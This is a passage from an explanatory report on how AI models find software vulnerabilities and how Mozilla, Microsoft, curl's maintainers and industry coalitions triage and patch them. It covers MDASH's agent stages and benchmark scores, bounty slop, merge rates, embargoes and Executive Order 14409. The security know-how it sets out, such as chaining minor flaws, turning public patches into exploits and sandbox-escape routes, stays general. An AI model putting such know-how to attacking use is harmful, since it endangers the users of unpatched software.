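Holley's post allows a rough check on the months between. Antipov reports that Mozilla had fixed more than seven times as many security flaws since February as in the same period of 2025. At 20 to 30 fixes a month in 2025, that makes at least 1,260 to 1,890 from February to October. Subtracting the fixes made in the first three months leaves an average of about 120 to 220 a month from May onwards. By this estimate, Mozilla fixed at least as many flaws in October as in the average month since the April peak.

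The record therefore neither supports nor refutes Mozilla's prediction so far. Models improved over these months, Mozilla searched more of the code, and outsiders sent more reports, all of which would raise the number of fixes even if fewer flaws remained. It would help to know how old the newly found flaws are, or how many more Mythos Preview would find if Mozilla ran it again on the same files. In May, Mozilla wrote that it had not yet found all the flaws.

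The same post has better evidence for another way to reduce the danger. Researchers had repeatedly escaped the sandbox by altering certain shared objects in Firefox's most privileged process. Mozilla made those objects unchangeable by default instead of fixing each case. It later found many failed attempts by the models to use this route in its logs.

### Microsoft's queue

Much less is public about Microsoft's repairs. In July 2026 the investigative newsroom ProPublica described a recording and slides from an internal Microsoft meeting in mid-May. Mythos had found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, the company's document-sharing software, in April alone, and even more in the first half of May. Across products such as Microsoft 365, Teams and Copilot, it had found hundreds of critical and important flaws, most of which Microsoft had yet to patch.

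About 50 full-time employees had access to the model. Their managers treated May 31 as the date the rest of the world would catch up, and engineering manager Hans Andersen urged teams to clear their April bugs before then. "They're not profound and exotic, but they're real," Andersen said of the findings, adding that many were exploitable.

The SharePoint group planned to fix the critical flaws first, turn to the important ones in August, and then fix about 300 moderate ones. The documents did not mention low-severity flaws.

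The drawback of Microsoft's order of repair is that an attacker can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, as Mythos can. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency (NSA), told ProPublica that Microsoft's approach may underestimate this risk and that companies should add staff to fix flaws of every severity. Nguyen now advises Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter, but his technical point is sound. Mozilla took the broader approach with Firefox 150, where a third of the 271 repairs were for flaws of moderate or low severity.

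Microsoft defended how it prioritizes repairs. A spokesperson said the company considers how easily attackers could exploit a flaw and how customers would be affected, and has long considered how flaws can be chained together. Microsoft also said it constantly reconsiders whether to upgrade flaws rated low or moderate. It played down the May 31 deadline and declined to say how many bugs it had patched since the meeting.

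Microsoft's monthly updates have grown much larger since then. The company releases most of its security fixes on one Tuesday a month, known as Patch Tuesday. ProPublica reports more than 200 fixes in June and more than 600 in July. Only seven of the July flaws were of low or moderate severity, but hackers were already exploiting one of those seven. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the company fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than it had fixed in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume.

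At that rate, Microsoft could have cleared the April findings many times over. But the totals cover many products and flaws from many sources, so they don't show how much of the SharePoint queue is left.

### MDASH, a system of more than 100 agents

Microsoft also has a search system of its own, codenamed MDASH, which runs on models from several developers. Some of the people who built it came from Team Atlanta, the winners of DARPA's contest. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes five stages, shown here with the image library from earlier:

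- **Prepare.** MDASH indexes the code and studies its past changes to map where an attacker could get in. In the image library, that includes the code that opens a stranger's file.
- **Scan.** Specialised "auditor" agents read the code along those routes and write down suspected flaws with their evidence. One might report that nothing checks the length of the caption.
- **Validate.** "Debater" agents argue for and against each suspicion, including whether an outsider's image could really reach the faulty line.
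- **Dedupe.** The system merges reports of the same flaw, for example those that a single patch would fix.
- **Prove.** An agent builds an input that triggers the flaw and runs it, if the type of flaw allows this. Here it would make an image with an overlong caption.

MDASH uses one powerful model for the hardest reasoning, a cheaper one for much of the debating, and a second powerful model for an independent opinion. If a debater can't refute a suspicion, MDASH gives it more weight.

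Microsoft's engineers can add plug-ins that supply knowledge general models lack. CLFS, a part of Windows that keeps logs for other programs, accepts only files with a complicated internal structure. The team wrote a plug-in that builds log files with this structure to test suspected flaws.

Among other flaws, MDASH found one in the Windows service that exchanges encryption keys for private network connections. Two parts of the program held the address of the same block of memory, and each released it when finished. An attacker without a password could use this to run code with very high privileges on some servers. The mistake spanned six source files, but the same program handled the situation correctly elsewhere. Comparing the faulty code with the correct code exposed the flaw, much as Opus 4.6 had found the one in GhostScript. Microsoft patched it in April.

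### How MDASH scored on known flaws

Microsoft tested MDASH on old copies of two Windows components to see whether it would find flaws that people later reported and Microsoft confirmed. It also ran two other tests.

| Test | Result | What made it easier or harder |
|---|---|---|
| CLFS, 28 flaws from five years | 96% found | Microsoft had written a plug-in for this component |
| Windows network code (tcpip.sys), 7 flaws from five years | 100% found | Very few cases |
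| StorageDrive, 21 planted flaws | All found, no false positives | Small practice program, never published |
| CyberGym, 1,507 known open-source flaws | 88.45% in May | MDASH received a description of each flaw |

The 96% means that MDASH missed one of the 28 flaws. All the flaws came from real reports, so the result is better evidence than a test on planted flaws would give. Microsoft cautions that it doesn't predict how many future CLFS flaws the system will find. The test may also have been too easy, because Microsoft designed the agents by studying past vulnerabilities and their patches, and it doesn't say whether it excluded the 35 test cases from that material. It also doesn't report the number of false alarms on the two Windows components, which would determine how much work the findings create for engineers.

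A later post, Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark*, reports that MDASH scored 96.5% on CyberGym after the team improved its early stages. That score counts any crash, even one caused by a flaw other than the intended one. MDASH failed on 52 tasks. It missed the flaw in eight, and in ten it found the flaw but rejected it as a false positive. In the other 34, it could not build an input that proved the flaw, often because the program accepted only complex files such as fonts or PDFs.

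The debate can lead the agents to reject real flaws, as it did in ten cases. In one, the scanning agent described a real flaw only vaguely, saying it might occur if other code released the memory. The validating agent found no way for that to happen and dismissed the report. A newer model named the exact line that released the memory, which gave the validator something to check.

With the newest models Microsoft tried, MDASH solved up to 23 of the 52 failed tasks. This suggests that the model matters a good deal, at least on the hardest cases, although Microsoft says the system around the model matters more.

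Microsoft credited MDASH with finding 16 Windows flaws in May and ten in June, including three in Hyper-V, which isolates virtual machines that share a computer. Those ten were a small part of the more than 200 fixes in June, though Microsoft may have listed only some of MDASH's findings. By then, Microsoft's Windows, Azure and identity teams were using the system regularly. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has also piloted it on open-source projects. Findings appear in the tools engineers already use to review code, and each has an owner responsible for the fix.

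### Why Microsoft has the harder job

Mozilla mostly repairs one program, while Microsoft has to repair Windows, Azure, SharePoint, Teams and many others, and some of their code is decades old. Microsoft says that most of this code was not in language models' training data, because it is private, and that parts of Windows follow rules found nowhere else. Firefox's code is public, so models have probably been trained on a lot of it.

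Compatibility also limits what Microsoft can change. Businesses use Windows to run old accounting programs, printers and factory machines. Some of these depend on outdated quirks in Windows, so a repair that removes one can stop a factory. Mozilla has to keep websites working, but it can test Firefox in fewer environments and correct a mistake quickly. Mozilla also maintains older versions of Firefox. On November 24, its list of security advisories included fixes for Firefox 161 and for two long-term versions, which suit organisations that want fewer changes.

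Fixes also reach Firefox and Windows users differently. Most copies of Firefox update automatically, and Mozilla now releases updates every week. Microsoft can change its own cloud services directly, but it releases most Windows fixes once a month, and many companies test them before installing them on thousands of machines. SharePoint is available both as a cloud service and as software that customers run on their own servers, and those who run it themselves have to install the fixes.

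Microsoft's choices may explain some of the difference. Former employees told ProPublica that the company regards security repairs as a cost and prefers to put its best engineers on new products. ProPublica also describes Microsoft's security response centre as understaffed for years. Microsoft doesn't discuss staffing decisions but says it has invested heavily in people and in AI tools for triage.

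The evidence from the two companies also differs in ways that probably make Microsoft look somewhat worse than it should. Mozilla chose what to publish and counts only flaws it has fixed, so its figures would not show any backlog. Microsoft never meant to publish its slides, and they describe one moment in May, about a month after Glasswing began.

### Faults and risks from fast repairs

Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so the patch gap is a particular problem for the browser. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, show that an open-weight model could attack six recent releases using fixes that had not yet reached users. Each additional fix gives attackers another clue. Microsoft's private code gives them less help, though employees at the May meeting acknowledged that hackers have obtained parts of it over the years.

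Besides releasing updates more often, Mozilla has gone back to withholding the tests that accompany a fix until users can install the fix, because such a test can show how to trigger the flaw. Antipov reports that Mozilla also plans to release fixes for the code that displays pages at different times from fixes for the sandbox, so that an attacker who studied the latest changes would learn only half of what an attack requires. Mozilla has not set a date for staggering the releases. It says it doesn't want the plan to slow down repairs, and browsers need a few days of testing in any case.

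Updates can also break the systems they are supposed to protect. On November 17, 2026, NSANet, the internal network NSA staff use to exchange classified information, went down. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, attributed the outage to patches for PHP, a programming language that many websites use. In a television interview quoted in Matishak (2026), *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, he said some systems had not come back up as expected after patching. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources for the same explanation.

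The disruption lasted three days. Matishak (2026) reports in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* that the agency closed its Maryland campus to most employees on the first evening, then staggered their arrival the next day because too many logins at once would have strained the network. Sources told Matishak that intelligence work continued. Officials said there had been no cyberattack.

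It is less certain that haste was to blame. The NSA's statement, quoted in *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down* (Toropin and Tucker, 2026), refers to "scheduled routine maintenance", and the agency gave no details of how it had tested the patches. Matishak reported on the second day of the outage that it was still unknown whether AI or a person had found the flaw the patches were meant to fix.

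Even so, administrators with hundreds of patches to install each month have less time to test each one. Installing a patch immediately may take down a working system, but testing it for a week first gives attackers that week to study the fix and exploit the flaw.

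## curl and Patch the Planet: sending maintainers reports or finished fixes

The free program and library curl transfers data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project almost 30 years ago, estimates that it has perhaps 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and online services. No company or foundation owns curl, so nobody can assign engineers to a flaw the way Mozilla and Microsoft can. A small team of maintainers handles every security report. Stenberg has written about these reports in unusual detail, so curl is a good case for seeing what happens to a model's findings after someone sends them.

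### From too many bad reports to too many good ones

In April 2019 curl began paying people who reported vulnerabilities, with the help of HackerOne, which runs such programs. By 2025 many of the reports were AI-written junk, which Stenberg calls slop. Maintainers had to read these reports to find out that the flaws they described didn't exist, and the reward gave people a reason to keep sending them. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg announced that curl would stop the payments on January 31. He hoped this would reduce what he called "terror reporting".

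The reports improved within weeks. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and almost all of them were written with AI. The maintainers confirmed 15% to 16% of the reports as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. Many of the others described real bugs that were not vulnerabilities.

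Ending the bounty may have driven away some people who were guessing. But maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, wolfSSL and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same change, so better models were probably the main cause. According to Anthropic, the best models found under 20% of the known flaws in the CyberGym test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

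Some projects still complain of slop. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey in which the largest projects were the most affected and their maintainers ranked burnout as their top concern. Part of the disagreement may be about what "slop" means, since Stenberg notes that many people use the word for anything an AI helped to write, including accurate reports.

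A good report creates more work than a bad one because maintainers can't just reject it. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg lists the steps: verify the claim, judge how serious it is, write a patch, find when the bug first appeared, write a public advisory, and discuss it all with the finder and the rest of the team. When he wrote this in May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

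Reading reports is also slow, because AI-written ones often run to hundreds of lines. *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, reports that the maintainers of ImageMagick, an image-processing program, needed 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a security report before they could start on a fix. At one report a day, reading alone would take a maintainer five to nine full working weeks a year.

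Between October 2023 and May 2026, curl rated every vulnerability it published as medium severity or lower. Stenberg still felt obliged to deal with every one, and wrote that his wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time.

Many projects have less help than curl, whose support contracts pay for some people to work on it full time. According to *Handling Your First GHSA*, Alpha-Omega's guide to security reports on GitHub, the people who check reports and write and release fixes are mostly unpaid volunteers.

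In July 2026, curl's maintainers took a month off from vulnerability reports. Paying customers could still get help, which gave other companies a reason to buy a support contract, but none did. Stenberg concluded that commercial users weren't worried. The lack of new contracts also fits Brundage's argument that each user of open-source code waits for somebody else to pay for its security.

The project made a more drastic change on October 26. Because it lacks the staff, it gave up coordinated disclosure for most vulnerabilities in curl, one of the most widely installed programs in the world. It now asks people to report flaws of low or medium severity in its public issue tracker, where anyone can help check the report, improve the fix or look for the same mistake nearby. Over 90% of submissions in recent years were of low or medium severity. Attackers can read the tracker too, perhaps weeks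 before a corrected version comes out. Stenberg accepts that risk only for minor flaws, and attributes the change entirely to the number of reports.

### Forty-five vulnerabilities in one email

Anthropic's OSS Scanner skips the outside review that slows down Project Glasswing. Projects apply to join, and Anthropic then scans their code from time to time and sends the findings without a human check. According to *OSS Scanner*, Anthropic built the service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

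curl joined at the end of October. On November 5 its maintainers received an automated email that reported 45 vulnerabilities, along with 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg entered the 45 in the public tracker over several days to soften the impact on the team. VulnCheck looked at the 34 that were public by November 9. The maintainers had rejected 19 of them as vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to assess the other nine.

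Stenberg later published the result for all 45:

| Maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The maintainers may have changed their minds about the sixth vulnerability in VulnCheck's count, or another finder may have reported it. The report they called completely wrong described curl's correct behaviour as the flaw, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

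### How a real bug can fail to be a vulnerability

Suppose a program asks the image library from earlier to shrink a picture to a width of zero, contrary to the library's documentation, and the library crashes. The crash is a real bug worth fixing, but it isn't a vulnerability because a stranger can't cause it by supplying an image.

Three findings from Mythos Preview were rejected for a similar reason. In May, someone with access to the model scanned curl and sent the maintainers a report with five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After a few hours of checking, the security team agreed with one, which it rated low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained.

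Sometimes a bug is real, but the conditions for exploiting it are too unlikely for it to count as a vulnerability. A website's certificate can cover every address that has a name in front of ".example.com". curl wrongly accepted such a certificate for ".example.com" with nothing before the dot. This was a mistake in a security check, but the internet's naming system doesn't allow that address, so an attack would mostly require someone who already had access to the victim's computer. The maintainers fixed the bug in December 2025 without requesting a CVE entry. The finder appealed to MITRE, which oversees the CVE catalogue, and MITRE sided with curl in June 2026.

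Stenberg has a practical reason to be strict, because every CVE entry for curl sends security teams around the world looking for copies to update, even if the flaw could never hurt anyone. But a project looks better with fewer entries, and curl has been gradually raising its standard for a low-severity vulnerability. Some of the 36 ordinary bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a few years ago.

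Anthropic's true positive rate only requires a bug to be real. By roughly that standard, 41 of the 45 reports (91%) were true positives, close to the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard, even though nobody had reviewed these reports. VulnCheck treats curl's rejections as grounds for doubting Anthropic's rate, but curl applied a different standard, by which only 11% of the reports were vulnerabilities.

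On September 15, before curl enrolled, Luna Tong of Anthropic had also used the scanner to find a much worse flaw, which could in principle let a malicious server run code on a computer that was uploading a file to it. Stenberg thinks a crash is far more likely, because a takeover requires many conditions to hold at once. Still, curl rated its severity high, a rating it had given only two other flaws since 2021. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks.

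Stenberg praised Tong's report and the demonstration that came with it, but wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if later batches were as trivial as the batch of 45. Withdrawing would save the maintainers a lot of reading, but they might then learn of the scanner's next serious find later or not at all.

### FFmpeg, Google and who pays for the fix

The volunteers who maintain the video library FFmpeg argued publicly with Google in autumn 2025. Google's AI tool Big Sleep had found a memory error in FFmpeg's decoder for a video format from 1990s LucasArts computer games. The volunteers fixed the error but called the report "CVE slop". They objected that one of the world's richest companies, which uses FFmpeg itself, was running AI on code written as a hobby and leaving volunteers to fix the flaws before a publication deadline. They wanted Google to send patches or money with its reports.

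Google's defenders replied that the flaw was real and that the format's age offered little protection, because FFmpeg included the decoder by default and an attacker can choose which format to send. If Google had kept quiet to spare the volunteers, users would have remained exposed to anyone else who found the flaw. Google had also paid for the search and given away the result.

Google's side had the better argument about whether to report the flaw, but that doesn't mean volunteers should have to fix it. A company that can afford to search a project's code can usually afford to write the patch, and the company, unlike the volunteers, chose when the work would start. Google has since begun attaching CodeMender's patches to some OSS-Fuzz reports.

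Many of the 45 reports to curl included a patch. Some of the patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through the long report and write the fix.

### How Patch the Planet works

In June 2026 OpenAI and Trail of Bits, the security company that came second in DARPA's contest, started a programme in which engineers do most of this work before a maintainer sees anything. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the engineers first ask a project's maintainers what they want, such as patches, help checking reports or better automated tests. They then search the code with OpenAI's models, mainly GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work.

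Engineers reproduce each finding by hand, compare it with the project's documentation, remove duplicates and correct the severity. They then write patches and tests for the remaining findings and submit them through the project's usual channels. The maintainers decide which changes to accept and when to publish. Projects also receive free use of OpenAI's products, and HackerOne and the security firm Calif help with triage and disclosure.

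Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* describes a search in which engineers asked GPT-5.5-Cyber to find remotely exploitable flaws in a heavily reviewed C library, without telling it how. The model rejected another reading of the code as wasteful and set up fuzzers for about a dozen entry points, with test inputs drawn from the library's existing tests. One fuzzer imitated an operating system that could not accept data fast enough, which put the library into states that earlier tests had not reached. The whole setup took less than a day. Trail of Bits estimates that one of its specialists would have needed two to three weeks.

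Another system starts from old CVE entries and automates variant analysis, the method Big Sleep used on SQLite. Several agents try to dismiss each candidate vulnerability as false or already known, and an engineer examines the rest.

The team also ran different cryptography libraries on the same inputs. If one library accepts a certificate and another rejects it, at least one of them may have a bug. Engineers have long used this method, but it requires code that connects each library to a common test. Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, wrote that code, and the team had results in days instead of weeks or months.

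### Duplicates, false alarms and severity

Trail of Bits considers duplicates the easiest of the three triage problems. Even a simple AI tool can check whether a new report concerns the same lines of code as an open one.

False alarms and wrong severity ratings are harder to prevent, because doing so requires information about what the project promises its users. Without guidance, the models rated everything critical. General filtering tools helped only up to a point. It worked much better to give the models the project's own description of what it protects against and what it leaves to others. For example, giving them the security documentation of pyca/cryptography, a Python library, greatly reduced the number of false candidates.

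Trail of Bits therefore advises projects to write these rules down and to add a file called AGENTS.md that lists the documents AI tools should read. This takes little work and helps with reports from any finder who uses the file. For the image library, one sentence forbidding programs from requesting a width of zero could prevent a series of reports. Documentation can't rule out every case in advance, though. curl already has a lot of it, and three of Mythos Preview's five findings still contradicted it.

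### From 19 projects to 70

In the first week, the engineers worked on 19 projects, including curl, Python and Go. They proposed 64 changes, of which maintainers accepted 37, and filed 51 public reports, of which maintainers closed 19 with a fix. These figures leave out flaws the engineers reported privately, which probably include most of the serious ones.

Many of the 64 changes didn't repair a vulnerability. At python.org the engineers added an automatic check for insecure settings that runs whenever someone changes the site's build process. Other changes clarified a confirmation message for administrators or added a missing feature. Trail of Bits thinks its best contributions may not have been bug or security fixes. Such improvements can prevent future flaws, but nobody can count how many.

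The programme's engineers privately reported eight flaws in aiohttp, a Python library for web traffic, and the maintainers wrote and accepted all eight fixes themselves within hours. This suggests that a project with attentive maintainers may need only an accurate report rather than a finished patch.

The programme has grown since that first week. Trail of Bits' public dashboard showed 2,036 potential bugs reported in 70 codebases. Maintainers had accepted fixes for 466 (23%), and fixes for another 213 were waiting for a decision. The remaining 1,357 had no fix under way, though some needed none because they had been closed during triage.

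The dashboard's list of findings also shows why 2,036 is a poor measure of danger. Much of the list concerns Scapy, a tool for creating and inspecting network traffic. Dozens of entries describe malformed messages that make Scapy stop recording. Each flaw may need its own repair, but together they matter less than a single flaw that lets an attacker take over a server. The severity ratings are also inconsistent, since some of these entries are rated high and others that look much the same are rated medium.

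### Thousands of findings, 99 reports

GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, piloted a smaller version of the same idea with MDASH, the system Microsoft uses to search Windows for vulnerabilities. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that the pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects, including ImageMagick, the web server Caddy and the networking library Netty.

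According to 商傳媒, a Microsoft security model did the first scan, and GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked by hand that each problem was real and worked out a specific way to fix it. By November 15, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes were in official releases.

The manual checks took about two days per project, and each project produced an average of 16 or 17 finished reports. Each report therefore took about an hour if the two days were one person's time, or nearly seven hours if all seven researchers worked both days. The first figure is as long as a maintainer takes to read and understand a report, and the second is several times longer, but the researchers' time also included rejecting false findings and planning repairs. A Netty maintainer said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that fixing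 them depended entirely on the maintainers' limited time.

### Why the merge rates aren't comparable

Maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported under Project Glasswing, while two of the rates for checked fixes are close to 60%. This gap doesn't show that checked fixes work four or five times as well as reports, because the batch of unchecked reports that curl received has the highest rate of all.

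| Programme | What it sent | What maintainers did | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the Planet, first week | 64 proposed changes | Accepted 37 | 58% |
| Patch the Planet, dashboard | 2,036 potential bugs | Accepted fixes for 466 | 23% |
| GitHub and Microsoft pilot | 99 checked reports | Fixed 55 | 56% |
| OSS Scanner, curl only | 45 unchecked reports | Dealt with about 30 | 67% |

Of the 41 real problems in curl's batch, 11 were still open when Stenberg wrote about them, so about 30 had been closed. Only five of the 41 were vulnerabilities. The high fix rate mostly reflects curl's conscientious maintainers, who also fix ordinary bugs.

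The programmes also start counting at different points. GitHub and Microsoft left out the thousands of findings they rejected before contacting anyone, while Patch the Planet's dashboard includes reports that turned out to need no action. A proposed change is easier to accept than a report because the code is already written, and the change may have nothing to do with security.

What counts as a fix also varies. In the GitHub pilot, the share falls from 56% to 14% if only fixes in an official release count, and users are protected only once they install such a release. The timing of the count matters too, because a programme that has just sent a large batch will seem to do badly even if maintainers are working quickly.

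Finally, the maintainers who join these programmes have asked for help or agreed to it, unlike those of many of the 680 projects that Anthropic contacted under Project Glasswing. A fair test would send similar flaws to similar projects, half as reports and half as finished fixes, and measure how many hours the maintainers spent and how soon users received a corrected version. None of the programmes has published such a comparison, so the argument for finished fixes rests mainly on the hours that maintainers describe losing to reports. Those accounts are good evidence that the work needs more people, but they provide little evidence of how much time each programme saves.

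### Decisions that stay with the maintainer

A flaw may have more than one correct patch. Some web addresses contain a numerical IP address followed by a stray dot, which caused one of curl's certificate checks to go wrong. curl could either reject such addresses or ignore the dot. Stenberg chose to ignore it, as browsers seem to do, and at least one user complained because their program relied on getting an error. A test can confirm that either patch fixes the flaw, but someone still has to decide how curl should behave.

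Deciding whether a bug is a vulnerability also takes judgement, and experts can change their minds. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, describes confirming a seventh vulnerability for the next release one Friday, then deciding the same afternoon that it was just a bug. An outside engineer can prepare the evidence for such a decision, but the maintainers will be responsible for the decision and have to maintain the code for years.

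Maintainers also decide when to release. curl's team could have published a fix for the serious September flaw within days, but it feared that rushing would introduce new mistakes. It shortened its usual eight-week release cycle to six weeks and used the time to include fixes for 21 lesser vulnerabilities.

Outside engineers can take over much of the checking, patch writing and testing, but they are scarce too. Trail of Bits assigned its entire security research staff to the first phase of Patch the Planet, and after one week there was already a growing waiting list.

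## Akrites and Gold Eagle: shared handling of reports and patches

Finished fixes save a maintainer work, but several organisations may still report the same flaw to the same maintainer. In the summer of 2026 the Linux Foundation, the security company Chainguard and the US government each launched a scheme to collect findings from many organisations, remove duplicates and coordinate repairs.

### Five companies and one library

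Suppose five companies each run a strong model on the image library from the earlier example. All five find the overlong-caption flaw. Three also find the same mistake in the code that reads titles, and each company finds one flaw that the others miss. The maintainer receives five long reports with 13 findings in total, but these cover only seven different flaws.

Three of the companies attach a patch for the caption flaw. One rejects any image whose caption is too long, another cuts the caption to 100 characters, and the third sets aside more memory. Each patch works, but the maintainer can accept only one. If the companies put their patches into their own products without waiting, the same photograph will open in the browser and fail in the messaging app. Meanwhile, five companies know about an unfixed flaw, and any of them could leak it.

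Real projects have the same problem. Poireault (2026) reports in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* that in May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable." Different researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. Messages to the security inbox of OpenSSL, an encryption library, rose from about nine a month to about 70.

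### How Akrites handles a report

The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit organisation that supports many open-source projects, announced Akrites on June 25. Its 20 or so founding members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the banks Citi and JPMorganChase, and the telecoms companies Ericsson and Vodafone. They share a security incident response team, which is meant to give maintainers one group to deal with instead of dozens.

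In *Re: Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, a message to a public mailing list, the team's director, Francis Perron (2026), describes the team's default procedure. The team checks each finding, merges duplicates, adds useful detail and prepares a patch before disclosing anything. It tries to involve the maintainer while still working on the patch, and it follows a large project's existing rules for security reports. In the example, the maintainer would get one list of seven flaws, with a proposed patch for each.

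Akrites is building its platform on VINCE, a system that CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University developed in 2020 for coordinating disclosures. *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026) reports that language models will help remove duplicate reports and write patches. Akrites plans to release the finished platform as open source.

Neither Akrites' launch announcement nor the open letter that accompanied it, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, contains a rule on which members may read reports of unpublished flaws. The letter calls confidentiality "non-negotiable" and acknowledges that every additional party that knows about a flaw makes a leak more likely. The engineers who write the patches must see at least some of the reports. Each of the roughly 20 members lends Akrites between one and ten engineers, for a total of between 20 and 200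 people whose own employers probably use the affected software.

If a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites will act as "maintainer of last resort" and publish a fix for the latest version. This phrase caused some alarm. One critic on the mailing list had heard that Akrites would take over any project that didn't fix its flaws fast enough. David Wheeler (2026), who works for the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, replied that Akrites steps in only when nobody is maintaining the package.

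That still leaves the case of a maintainer who occasionally changes the code but ignores security reports. An open-source licence may also let Akrites publish a repaired copy but not use the project's name. Users would then have to learn that the copy exists and switch to it.

Members fund the work through fees at three levels and contribute their engineers' time. Alpha-Omega, the Linux Foundation's fund for open-source security, is providing the first money, but the announcement doesn't include an amount.

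### Athena's private fixes

Chainguard sells secured versions of open-source packages. In mid-June it launched Athena, a coalition whose founding members include the banks BNY and JPMorganChase and the network companies Cisco and Cloudflare (Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainguard, JPMorgan, BNY Team Up to Secure Open Source from AI Threats* lists them all). Some members have early access to restricted models through programmes such as Project Glasswing. Quincy Castro, Chainguard's head of information security, told Poireault that banks had been using these models to find flaws they weren't equipped to fix.

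Chainguard's *The industry coalition to protect open source software from AI attacks* describes what happens to a finding:

1. A member submits it through an encrypted portal.
2. Chainguard merges duplicates, works out when the flaw entered the code and checks whether the latest version still has it.
3. Chainguard builds a repaired version of the package, which members can use for 30 days before the flaw becomes public.
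4. Companies that run networks or security products add rules to block attacks. For the image library, such a rule might stop any image with an overlong caption before it reaches a website.
5. Chainguard passes the fix to Akrites, which works with the maintainer to get it into the original project. If only older versions have the flaw, Chainguard handles disclosure itself and publishes the patch files for everyone.

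Akrites and Athena cooperate, and Chainguard, Cisco and JPMorganChase belong to both, but the two treat maintainers differently. Chainguard said in a July press release that Athena hands a finding to Akrites once Athena has built the fix and its partners have put their protections in place. If so, a bank could be using a repaired library before the library's maintainer knows about the flaw.

### Is it fair to fix members' copies first?

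During those 30 days, a bank in the coalition has a fix, while a hospital outside it still runs the faulty library. The volunteers who wrote the library may also be waiting for the fix. At the launch of Akrites, Mehran Farimani, head of the security company RapidFort, warned against fragmenting open source "behind proprietary walls". Farimani didn't name Athena, but the description fits a repaired version that only members can download.

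Chainguard replies that a rural water plant or a regional hospital with one IT worker wouldn't install a patch in time anyway, and that the network rules protect such places even if they do nothing. This is a reasonable answer for a website whose traffic passes through one of the partners. But the rules don't help a hospital scanner that reads an image from a disc, or an organisation whose suppliers have nothing to do with Athena.

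Chainguard also argues that without a coalition, every large company would quietly patch its own copy. That is probably true, since banks with strong models and their own engineers have no reason to wait. Athena improves on that because the fix eventually reaches everyone. But that doesn't justify making the maintainer wait until members have had their 30 days. Chainguard could send the fix upstream the day it was ready, and the network partners could add their rules while the maintainer reviewed it.

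A further, practical objection is that the more members receive early fixes, the harder it is to keep clues about the flaws from leaking. Anyone who has both the ordinary package and the repaired one can compare them and work out the flaw, as attackers do with public patches. A rule that blocks an attack also partly reveals what the attack looks like.

Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, doubts that secrecy is worth the trouble. If a language model can find a flaw, Corbet argues, the flaw isn't really secret, and keeping quiet about it may only delay the fix. One person replied to Corbet's post that this holds for the easy flaws, but that once those are gone, access to a leading model won't be enough to find the rest.

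By August, Akrites had received thousands of reports, and its chief technology officer, Christopher Robinson, estimated that 30% were duplicates. At that rate, 100 reports would cover 70 different flaws. At most 30 of those could have been reported more than once, so at least 40, or 57%, were reported only once. A single report doesn't prove that no attacker has found the flaw, but the figure suggests that many flaws are still hard enough to find for a few weeks of secrecy to be useful. It gives less support to long embargoes, because a substantial minority of the flaws may have been found by two people within about two months.

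### What Executive Order 14409 requires

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" and required the secretary to consult the national cyber director, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. Participation was voluntary for AI companies and infrastructure operators.

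Under the order, the clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate searches so that organisations don't repeat each other's work, to find and confirm vulnerabilities, and to decide which repairs come first and help distribute the patches. That is more ambitious than Akrites, which mainly handles flaws that others have found.

Another section of the order gave the agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how good AI models are at cyberattacks and cyberdefence. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also calls for a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. It rules out using this section to require a licence for releasing a model.

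CISA's guidance is also supposed to make defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier to obtain for small organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The order provides no new money for this, but it directs the White House budget office to look for existing grants that could support AI tools for finding vulnerabilities.

### How Gold Eagle works

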